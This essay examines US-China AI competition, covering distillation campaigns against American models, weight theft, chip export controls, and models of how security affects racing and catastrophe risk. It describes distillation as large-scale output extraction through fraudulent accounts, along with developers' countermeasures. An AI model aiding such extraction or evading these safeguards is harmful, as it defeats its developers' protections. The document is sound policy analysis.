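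### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 statement published by the company that distillation can bring the best Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, but can't make them equal or better. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls. The company does not say how much of that lead each measure would provide, and it has a commercial interest in both.

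Epoch AI examined whether distillation could make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch found signs that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given ability severalfold. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch tentatively concluded that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage but does not eliminate it. It may save more compute for a lab that wants only a few specific skills.

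*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation gets too much credit. On this view, the teacher model's answers mainly give the student model a starting point, and most of the improvement comes later, from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. DeepSeek's original R1 work showed that a model could learn to reason without such starting examples, although less efficiently. Chinese labs could also pay experts at home to write examples, as American labs do, but they distil because it is cheaper.

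The essay makes a strong case that Chinese labs would keep improving without access to American models. Its case about how fast is weaker, because higher costs would slow a lab short of money and chips. It also barely covers using a teacher model to grade a student model's attempts, which would bring distillation into the stage the essay treats as independent of it.

Lambert reaches a similar view by looking at the campaigns one by one. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have had a negligible effect on its next model, while the data collected by MiniMax and Moonshot could have meaningfully improved theirs. He doubts anyone could easily measure the benefit as a number of months.

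CNAS agrees that the effect of distillation is hard to measure. A proper test would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do better on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, which is consistent with heavy distillation but equally consistent with labs concentrating on skills customers will pay for. CNAS still thinks the distillation campaigns must be worthwhile, because competitive companies would not otherwise spend so much on them. That is reasonable, but a company would also distil if it saved money without saving much time.

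The best evidence so far is a reported slowdown at Chinese labs after access became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, says safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic caused it. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. One source said better safeguards were partly responsible for the delay, and that Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year. New restrictions on computing power could push the release into 2027.

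If that account is right, the safeguards contributed to a delay of perhaps a month or two, which the chip rules then lengthened. The account rests on anonymous sources, and a lab that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame outside obstacles. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months on each generation of models, but no public evidence shows that they would fall years behind without it.

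A distilled model can outperform its teacher at some tasks because its developer also adds its own training. The White House said in April that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

### Papers, new employers and stolen methods

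A competitor can sometimes reproduce a capability knowing little more than that it is possible. Epoch describes how a small academic team, knowing only the outline of the design, rebuilt much of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Its version scored about 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had built one in about two weeks.

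Even a lab that knows exactly what to do might need three months for a new training run, during which the leader keeps advancing. Most followers don't know exactly what to do and have to find out through experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai both use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for signs that followers need fewer experiments than leaders. The evidence was inconclusive because MiniMax fitted the pattern and Z.ai did not.

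Capabilities also leak when researchers change jobs. A researcher who moves to a competitor can't lawfully take documents or trade secrets, but will remember which approaches failed, and that alone can save months of experiments. California, where several leading labs are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

These exchanges run in both directions. American labs read DeepSeek's papers and can afford to hire from any lab. Epoch estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Epoch therefore doubts that copied ideas help the followers much more than the leaders.

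Theft of methods transfers knowledge in only one direction, and it could be faster than any of the lawful routes because the thief gets working methods without having to run the failed experiments. It is also the route with the least public evidence. The recording device case at OpenAI shows that such theft is a realistic worry, but not how often it succeeds.

### Closing one route of several

If a rival can reach the same capability by several routes, the fastest one determines when it catches up. Suppose that after a closed model's release a rival could match it in one month by stealing the weights, in five months by distillation, or in nine months through published research, hiring and its own work. A rule that makes theft impossible would then delay the rival by four months, not eight, because distillation is still available. A ban on distillation would not delay the rival if it could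 still steal the weights.

Theft is never certain, so the last column below assumes that the rival has a 20% chance of stealing the weights and that a mandate cuts this to 5%. All the inputs are invented.

| Policy | Delay if theft always succeeds without a mandate and never with one | Average delay if a mandate cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 1 month | 4.2 months |
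| Weight-security mandate only | 5 months | 4.8 months |
| Distillation blocked only | 1 month | 7.4 months |
| Both | 9 months | 8.6 months |

When theft is unlikely to begin with, the mandate alone adds only 0.6 months, while blocking distillation adds 3.2. The mandate's contribution is:

*months gained* = Δ*p* × (*delay by the next-fastest route* − *delay by theft*)

Δ*p* is again the cut in the chance of theft. With distillation open, the gain is 0.15 × (5 − 1), or 0.6 months. With distillation blocked, it is 0.15 × (9 − 1), or 1.2 months. Blocking distillation therefore doubles the value of weight security in this example. The critics' objection is strongest where governments guard the weights and ignore the other ways capabilities leak.

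Nobody can block distillation completely, and a partial block may only lead developers to distil from other models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot began using Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. If the new teacher models are nearly as good, the delay might rise from five months to six, and the mandate would then gain 0.75 months. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has acquired an ability, others can distil it from that developer's model.

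The mandate gains more time when the developer has not released the model, because a rival can't buy answers from it. If the developer holds the model back for three months, a rival needs eight months from the model's completion to distill it and still one month to steal it. The mandate then gains 1.05 months, about three quarters more than for a model already on sale.

The example also leaves out that a rival can combine the routes. Someone who steals weights can generate as many training answers as their chips allow, without fraudulent accounts and with the full probabilities that a paid service hides. They also have the exact model immediately, whereas a rival that distils must first train a student model, which may be weaker.

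### Measures against distillation

Developers have done most of the practical work so far. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect suspicious patterns, tightened checks on the types of account that resellers abuse most, and begun sharing warning signs with other labs and cloud companies. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

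The joint advisory suggests that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This could work well against a real campaign, since the rival might not notice until its model had got worse. But a wrongly suspected customer would also receive worse answers without knowing why.

Developers can't see all the traffic to their models. Amazon's cloud service, for example, sells access to Claude and promises not to share customers' prompts or answers with the models' developers. If a rival spreads its requests over several such services, each company sees only a small part of them. Companies are also unsure whether antitrust and privacy law lets them share information about these requests. CNAS wants the government to say that they may, and proposes a shared database of coded fingerprints of prompts, which would let companies spot matches without revealing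 the text.

A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026) that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that export controls don't cover it either. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department does not count answers from an online model as a controlled item. Even blacklisting a reseller might therefore not stop American companies from serving it.

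A White House memo of 23 April 2026 accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns and promised to help companies defend themselves. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, distinguished legitimate distillation, which he called vital to open innovation, from large-scale covert copying. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation.

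Congress has considered two approaches. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April, would direct the government to identify and punish offenders. A later bipartisan bill would have the federal standards agency, NIST, write guidance on defences, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

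Critics of the first bill object that it relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that these terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics want the bill to apply only where there is both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to make the government publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names. This seems a better rule because it would cover the alleged campaigns without threatening researchers who train small models on a commercial model's answers.

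CNAS proposes that the president go further and use emergency economic powers to bar American companies from serving named resellers and labs. Labs that continued would face full financial sanctions. The threat might deter a large company such as Alibaba, which has business abroad to lose, but resellers can close and reopen under another name.

Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while developers sell access to their best models, and doubts any leading lab will stop selling it. Developers can still withhold individual models, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. Withholding a model makes distillation much harder, but it also makes the weights more valuable to steal, because a rival has no easier way to get the model's answers.

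## How chip export controls and weight security work together

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit how much computing power Chinese developers have for building and running models. Someone who steals a finished model doesn't need the chips that training it would have taken, so poor weight security weakens chip controls. Chip controls also limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, because every copy needs chips to run.

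### Training a model and running one

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and engineers call these the active parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Suppose training that model took 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold in California's SB 53. Dividing one by the other gives the amount of use that would cost as much computing as the training:

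(5 × 10^26) / (2 × 10^11) = 2.5 × 10^15 tokens

The computing that a thief avoids by stealing a model's weights could process 2.5 quadrillion tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its hacking tests, so this would be enough for a billion attempts of that length.

The table below converts this into Nvidia H200s, chips that the US government has let some Chinese companies buy. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. The table uses assumed speeds of 40% of that for training and 10% for generating text, which is slower because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. One copy of the model produces 50 tokens a second.

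| H200 chips | Time to train the model | Tokens a day from a stolen copy of the file | Copies running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,500 years | 0.7 billion | 160 |
| 760 | 52 years | 33 billion | 7,600 |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 430 billion | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 months | 4.3 trillion | 1 million |

A stock of chips far too small to train a model can still run thousands of copies of it. Theft saves more computing power than the table shows, because a developer also uses some on experiments and failed runs. But stealing a model saves only the computing power needed to develop that model, while smuggled chips can also train the next one.

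### Criminals, small states and China

Chip controls do very little against a criminal group, which could never have trained a frontier model but can easily buy or rent sixteen chips. The Business Times gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's newer B300. If a B300 sustains 10^15 useful operations a second in training, the final training run alone would cost about $1 billion. Renting eight B300s for five months to run the stolen model would cost about $207,000. Weight security therefore provides nearly all the protection against criminals, until an open-weight model of similar ability makes theft unnecessary.

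A small state might find the billion dollars needed to build a model but would probably lack the researchers to spend it well. If it stole a model it could not have built, its intelligence service could run thousands of copies on a few hundred chips. Few export controls are tight enough to keep so few chips from a determined government.

China already has capable laboratories and a large but limited stock of chips. Stealing this model would save a lab with 100,000 H200s nearly five months of training, and the lab could use those chips to run a million copies instead. A lab with 10,000 H200s would save four years. But many of the uses that matter most to a state, such as monitoring a population or automating AI research, need many copies and therefore many chips. In the earlier example of stolen models used for research, a thief short of chips gained 1.8 extra months of progress, compared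 with 5.4 for a thief as well equipped as the developer.

A modest number of chips would still be enough to train a new model on a stolen model's answers. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has alleged, Alibaba's, might have yielded 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Running the stolen model, 760 H200s could generate that many tokens in roughly 46 to 116 days.

### Anthropic's case for controlling chips

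Anthropic has repeatedly pressed for chip controls. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. According to his *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), China has plenty of engineers and added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Of the three resources Chhabra considers critical, energy, talent and computing power, China meaningfully lags only in computing power.

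Chhabra asked the government to block sales of the H200 to China and to stop Chinese companies from using American chips and models remotely. Chhabra considered chipmaking equipment an even more durable source of leverage than chips. A country can smuggle or stockpile finished chips, but it can hardly do the same with everything a chip factory needs. Equipment controls also matter for stolen models, because if China could make enough of its own chips, it could run as many copies of those models as it wanted.

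In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, after reports that US officials were considering such a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so a ban on open weights would not help. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly aligned. Open weights may make these risks worse, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

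The statement therefore proposes three other measures:

- **Restrict chips.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and should crack down on smuggling and workarounds. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips.
- **Stop industrial-scale distillation.** It lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
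- **Test all sufficiently capable models before release.** The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks in open and closed models alike, and would exempt less capable ones.

Testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it would be in China's interest.

Weight security is not on the list, although Anthropic had proposed a legal duty to protect weights only a month earlier. It belongs with the first two measures, because a rival that stole an American model would get around the chip controls more completely than one that distilled it. Theft is also an exception to Amodei's claim about what China can build without American chips, since it would let China match the best American model for a time, though not surpass it.

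### American chip rules in December 2026

The United States introduced its chip controls in 2022 and then tightened them, but in January 2026 it relaxed them for the H200. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, reviews licence applications for China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American users, and a requirement that buyers screen out unauthorised remote users. The seller also had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

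A Commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Shipments were small partly because China was issuing its own import licences case by case, a practice James (2026) describes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

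Sales then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as chief executive later that month. US policy still allows licences, so shipments could resume.

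A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November. It aims to stop Chinese companies from avoiding existing chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

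The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres linked together as one system count as one, which should prevent a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large training run across them. The rule also formally removes an unenforced 2025 control on exports of closed model weights.

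If companies obey it, this rule should make it very hard to train a frontier model on rented American chips. It does much less to stop someone from running a stolen model, since a single site could run 7,600 copies while staying under the threshold. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so most of the rule's effect is still to come.

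A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass them on (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Chinese companies cannot avoid the licence requirement by opening a foreign subsidiary, and this has been true since November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

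Congress may soon go further. Legislators have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. When the plan emerged in July, Beijing called the American curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

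### The critics' case

Critics argue that chips still get past the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. That is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales in its last reported quarter. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy 62,500 chips. If one lab had them all, it could train the model in the example in about seven and a half months.

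The total could be much larger. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion, and argues that stopping the diversion would not fix America's deeper problem of competitiveness. Huang denies that Nvidia broke any trade laws. On 3 December, senators asked how many chips had been diverted and how. McGuire (2026) examines what the senators still don't know in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Chinese developers have also rented American chips in Southeast Asia, a practice the controls did not cover until November.

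Chinese-made chips are another way around the controls, and James reports that they have taken over much of the home market. But China is short of chips, so a large share of its market may still be a small amount of computing power. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's percentage would halve even if its output stayed the same, as long as Nvidia's doubled.

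Chhabra's earlier figures imply a wider gap. If American chips are four times as capable and about a hundred times as numerous, total American output is about 400 times as large, compared with 25 times in the Huawei estimate. The two estimates cover different years and companies, so neither is precise. Even the smaller figure suggests that Chinese chips can't yet support China's largest training runs as well as American chips could, though they could run a stolen model far more easily than they could support those runs.

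A subtler objection is that chip scarcity forces Chinese developers to become efficient. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in late November, has 750 billion weights, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, about three or four times as many. Anthropic replies that finding such improvements takes many experiments, which require chips, so the side with more chips should find more improvements.

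A chip shortage may push a lab to look harder for efficiency gains while giving it fewer chances to find them. When a developer publishes an efficient model's weights, American labs can study the design and apply it with far more chips, so efficiency alone is unlikely to cancel the American advantage. But many of the same methods also reduce the number of chips needed to run each copy of a stolen model.

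Finally, the controls reduce American companies' sales. Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News. At the last quarter's rate, licensed H200 sales would bring Nvidia nearly $10 billion a year. The controls don't account for all of the lost sales, since Beijing was restricting imports too. Revenue is also a poor measure of the national interest, because every chip sold to a Chinese lab increases its capacity to train models and to run any it steals.

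Most of these objections show that the controls are less effective than their supporters would like, not that Chinese labs would gain nothing from unlimited chips. The labs themselves seem to think more chips would help. According to Anthropic's paper, leading Chinese labs call scarce computing power a chief constraint on their models and blame export controls for it. Anthropic favours the controls and may have chosen statements that support them, but the labs' executives have little reason to make American policy look effective.

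### Are the controls widening the gap?

In July, Chow (2026) described Chinese models as gaining on American ones in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. But in November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may be up to nine months behind, and attributed the pressure on Chinese developers to export controls and the crackdown on distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names DeepSeek and Z.ai among the labs whose flagship models are stalling.

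The nine-month lag is a forecast and an upper limit, and it would be a moderate increase at most. Released open models already trail by about five to eight months in general ability, and by eight to ten months on private tests, so on those tests a nine-month lag would be no increase.

The Business Times reports, citing people familiar with Moonshot, that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each Moonshot model is two months behind the frontier on release day, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and no other open developer does better, then a six-month gap lets the lag grow from two months to eight, with an average of five. A 12-month gap lets it grow to 14 months, with an average of eight, so losing the rented overseas chips would add three months to the average lag.

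That estimate could be too low, because a lab short of chips might also be further behind on release day. It could be too high if DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba released strong models in between, though the same restrictions affect them. Moonshot may also keep some of its foreign computing.

It is too early to say whether the November rule has widened the gap. By early December it had been in force for barely two weeks, and existing customers don't need licences until February. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late for other reasons, including better safeguards against distillation. The controls since 2022 have probably kept the gap larger than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without them. A clearer test will come in the first half of 2027, when Chinese models trained under the new rule should begin to appear.

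The size of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show what causes it. To work out how far China could catch up if American companies slowed down, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. This division is useful here because chip controls and weight security restrict different routes within the American part. If the homegrown part is large, both will achieve less than the measured gap suggests.

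### When each restriction helps the other

Chip export controls and weight security are complements when the aim is to keep a rival from reaching a given level of ability. Suppose that chip controls would delay China's own version of a model by six months, but a successful theft would cancel the delay. With a 20% chance of theft, the average delay is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 months. If better security lowers the chance to 5%, the average delay rises to 5.7 months. Security becomes more valuable as chip controls become more effective, because a theft would then cancel a longer delay.

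Chip export controls and weight security are partly substitutes when the aim is to limit how widely a rival can use a stolen model. A thief with 10,000 H200s could run 100,000 copies of the model in the example. At a 20% chance of theft, the thief runs 20,000 copies on average. Cutting the chance to 5% reduces the average to 5,000, and so does cutting the thief's chips by three quarters. Either measure alone removes 15,000 copies on average, but adding the second removes only 3,750 more.

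How well chip export controls can substitute for weight security depends on the harm. A state that wants to read a whole population's messages must run a great many copies of a model, so a chip shortage protects people even if the state has stolen the weights. A group looking for one serious flaw in a hospital's software may need only a few copies, and no realistic limit on chips would stop it.

After someone publishes an open-weight model as capable as a secured one, the supply of chips still limits how many copies a state can run, so chip controls replace weight security as the protection against large-scale uses. Neither gives much protection against small-scale uses. Preventing theft would also add less to the American lead if smuggling and domestic production gave Chinese labs as many chips as American ones, because the Chinese labs could then train equal models themselves.

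Tighter chip controls may also provoke more attempts at theft, because a lab that can't get enough chips has more to gain from stealing a finished model. If these attempts raised the chance of theft in the example from 20% to 30%, the average delay from the chip controls would fall from 4.8 months to 4.2. The labs that hold the weights would need better security to keep the delay at 4.8 months.

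## Whether better security speeds up the race

A mandate to protect weights could also make a catastrophe more likely, even if it prevents theft. If rivals can't copy the winner's model, coming first matters more, so developers and governments may race harder and leave less time to make each model safe.

In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan uses two extremes to illustrate the worry that better security speeds up the race. If anyone could steal a trained model, only a philanthropist would pay to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. If nobody could steal one, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to invest would be huge. Jordan thinks each step towards better security makes racing more attractive, but admits to being confused about the question. *Against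 racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that theft can erase much of a lead, which modestly lowers the expected benefit of racing.

### How a longer lead changes effort

A simple contest model shows how strong this effect could be. Two developers spend *x* and *y* on getting ahead, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total. If the prize is worth *V*, the first developer expects to gain:

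*gain* = *V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*

An extra dollar raises the first developer's chance of winning by *y* / (*x* + *y*)², so it keeps spending until *V* times that increase falls to one. The second developer faces the same choice, so *x* = *y* and the condition becomes *V* / 4*x* = 1. Each therefore spends a quarter of the prize. If every month of lead is worth the same amount, doubling the months a winner can keep its lead doubles both developers' spending, and neither becomes more likely to win.

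A free open-weight model ends a developer's lead even if the developer's own weights can't be stolen. In the table's hypothetical case, a rival steals poorly protected weights after three months and well-protected ones after twelve. Each month of lead is worth $4 billion, so each developer spends $1 billion for every month it expects the lead to last.

| Equally good open-weight model appears | Spending per developer, weak security | Spending per developer, strong security |
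|---|---|---|
| Never | $3bn | $12bn |
| After 8 months | $3bn | $8bn |
| After 5 months | $3bn | $5bn |
| After 2 months | $2bn | $2bn |

Strong security quadruples spending when there are no open models. When open models are five to eight months behind, roughly where they are now in general ability, it raises spending by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. Open models therefore weaken both the case for security and the objection that security speeds up the race, because both depend on how long a protected lead would last.

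The table assumes that both developers get better security, but a domestic mandate protects only domestic weights. Suppose there are no open models, and an American developer could keep a lead for twelve months but a foreign one for only three. Their prizes are then $48 billion and $12 billion. A developer with prize *V* facing a rival with prize *W* spends *V*²*W* / (*V* + *W*)², so American spending rises from $3 billion to about $7.7 billion. Foreign spending falls to $1.9 billion because the foreign developer is less likely to win.

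A foreign government might react differently. If it had been counting on stealing the winning AI system, better American security would make losing worse and give it a reason to spend more. The model also assumes that both sides can spend more if they want to. A company that already uses every chip and dollar it can get cannot respond to a bigger prize.

### From effort to risk

More effort speeds up AI development, but less than proportionally. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if a lab doubles the share of its computing power that it uses for research, from 25% to 50%, this period shortens only from 22 months to 18.

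The effect on risk can be much larger. In Gan's main case, three labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's total value, with a 75% chance of catastrophe when they race at full speed. If the prize is worth only a quarter of that total, the labs cut research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. If it is worth three quarters, they devote 95% to research and the chance rises to 81%. Slower research lowers the risk because the labs learn more about safety before reaching each new level of ability.

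A lead that is easier to keep would plausibly increase the prize, though Gan does not study weight security. The direction of the result is more believable than the percentages, which depend heavily on inputs Gan chose. Gan took the 75% from a scenario and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research.

In the same model, if all labs published their research findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because nobody could get ahead. Open-weight releases fall well short of this because they come months late and a developer can publish its weights while keeping much of its research private.

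### A lead as time for safety work

The opposite argument is that a secure lead lets the leader slow down. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its models safe and still be ahead. If the two were level, he said, each would have to worry that the other's models were unsafe and that the other would use them to dominate it.

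Amodei was defending export controls, but a theft of model weights would remove the same lead. If a leading developer can use a quarter of its lead for safety work, the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's favourable scenario would give it three to six months for that work. A lead of five to eight months would give it between one and two months.

A leader may have more time than that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower soon has little left to copy and needs 12 months to catch up through its own slower research. Halving the rate at which ideas spread extends the longest safe pause to about 15 months and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 29% to 18%. These figures assume the danger ends once either country completes the transition. They also cover leaks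 of research methods, which weight security alone would not stop. A theft of weights could close the gap all at once.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when a leader would want to pause. Two firms can change speed at any time, and the danger grows as the leading model gets further ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, the leader may advance to a chosen point and then wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. If a theft brought the firms level, they would both keep waiting only if they were not already too far ahead of safety research; otherwise, they would race.

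### Larger leads against higher stakes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which better security can raise or lower safety. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

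Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when:

*s* = Δ / *e*

The leader can therefore choose this much safety, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to overtake it. A theft reduces Δ, which makes the winner less careful. But if security prevents the loser from getting a copy of the winning model, losing becomes worse and *e* rises.

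In this model, security makes the winner safer if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity. Suppose that with secure weights the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 1, so the winner's safety is 0.4. Without security, theft cuts the lead to 0.1, but the prospect of catching up by theft also lowers enmity to 0.5, so safety is 0.2, half what it is with security. If theft cut the lead only to 0.3, safety without security would be 0.6, and protecting the weights would make the winner less careful.

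*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds similar opposing effects in a model of two states that must each race or pause. The states tend to race when they are nearly level, but one that is well ahead may pause. A bigger advantage for the winner makes a joint pause harder to sustain. Better security could increase both the lead and the winner's advantage, so the model does not show which effect is stronger.

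Armstrong and colleagues leave out the main mechanism of the contest model, because their teams can't improve their capability by spending more. They also assume that the second team gives up when catching up is too dangerous, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but this one suggests that a secure lead could make the follower more reckless even while it allows the leader to be careful.

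### When strong security arrives

In a LessWrong thread, Trevor Levin (tlevin) suggested that policy for models that greatly speed up AI research is mostly a matter of transparency and security. habryka, one of the site's developers, doubted the security part, arguing that AI companies have less reason to rush if rivals can catch up almost immediately. habryka was more concerned that a country unable to steal a rival's model can't check how good it is, and may race because it fears the worst.

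Formal models differ on whether such knowledge helps. In one case with two teams and maximum enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everybody knows every team's. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can secretly build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in their model watch and react to each other over time, whereas Armstrong's teams choose once. Competition between AI developers looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, so habryka's concern seems justified.

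Developers can protect weights without hiding what a model can do, for instance by letting outsiders test it. habryka replied that a rival with only online access couldn't tell whether it was testing the best model or a deliberately weakened one. A way to verify this would remove much of the objection to security.

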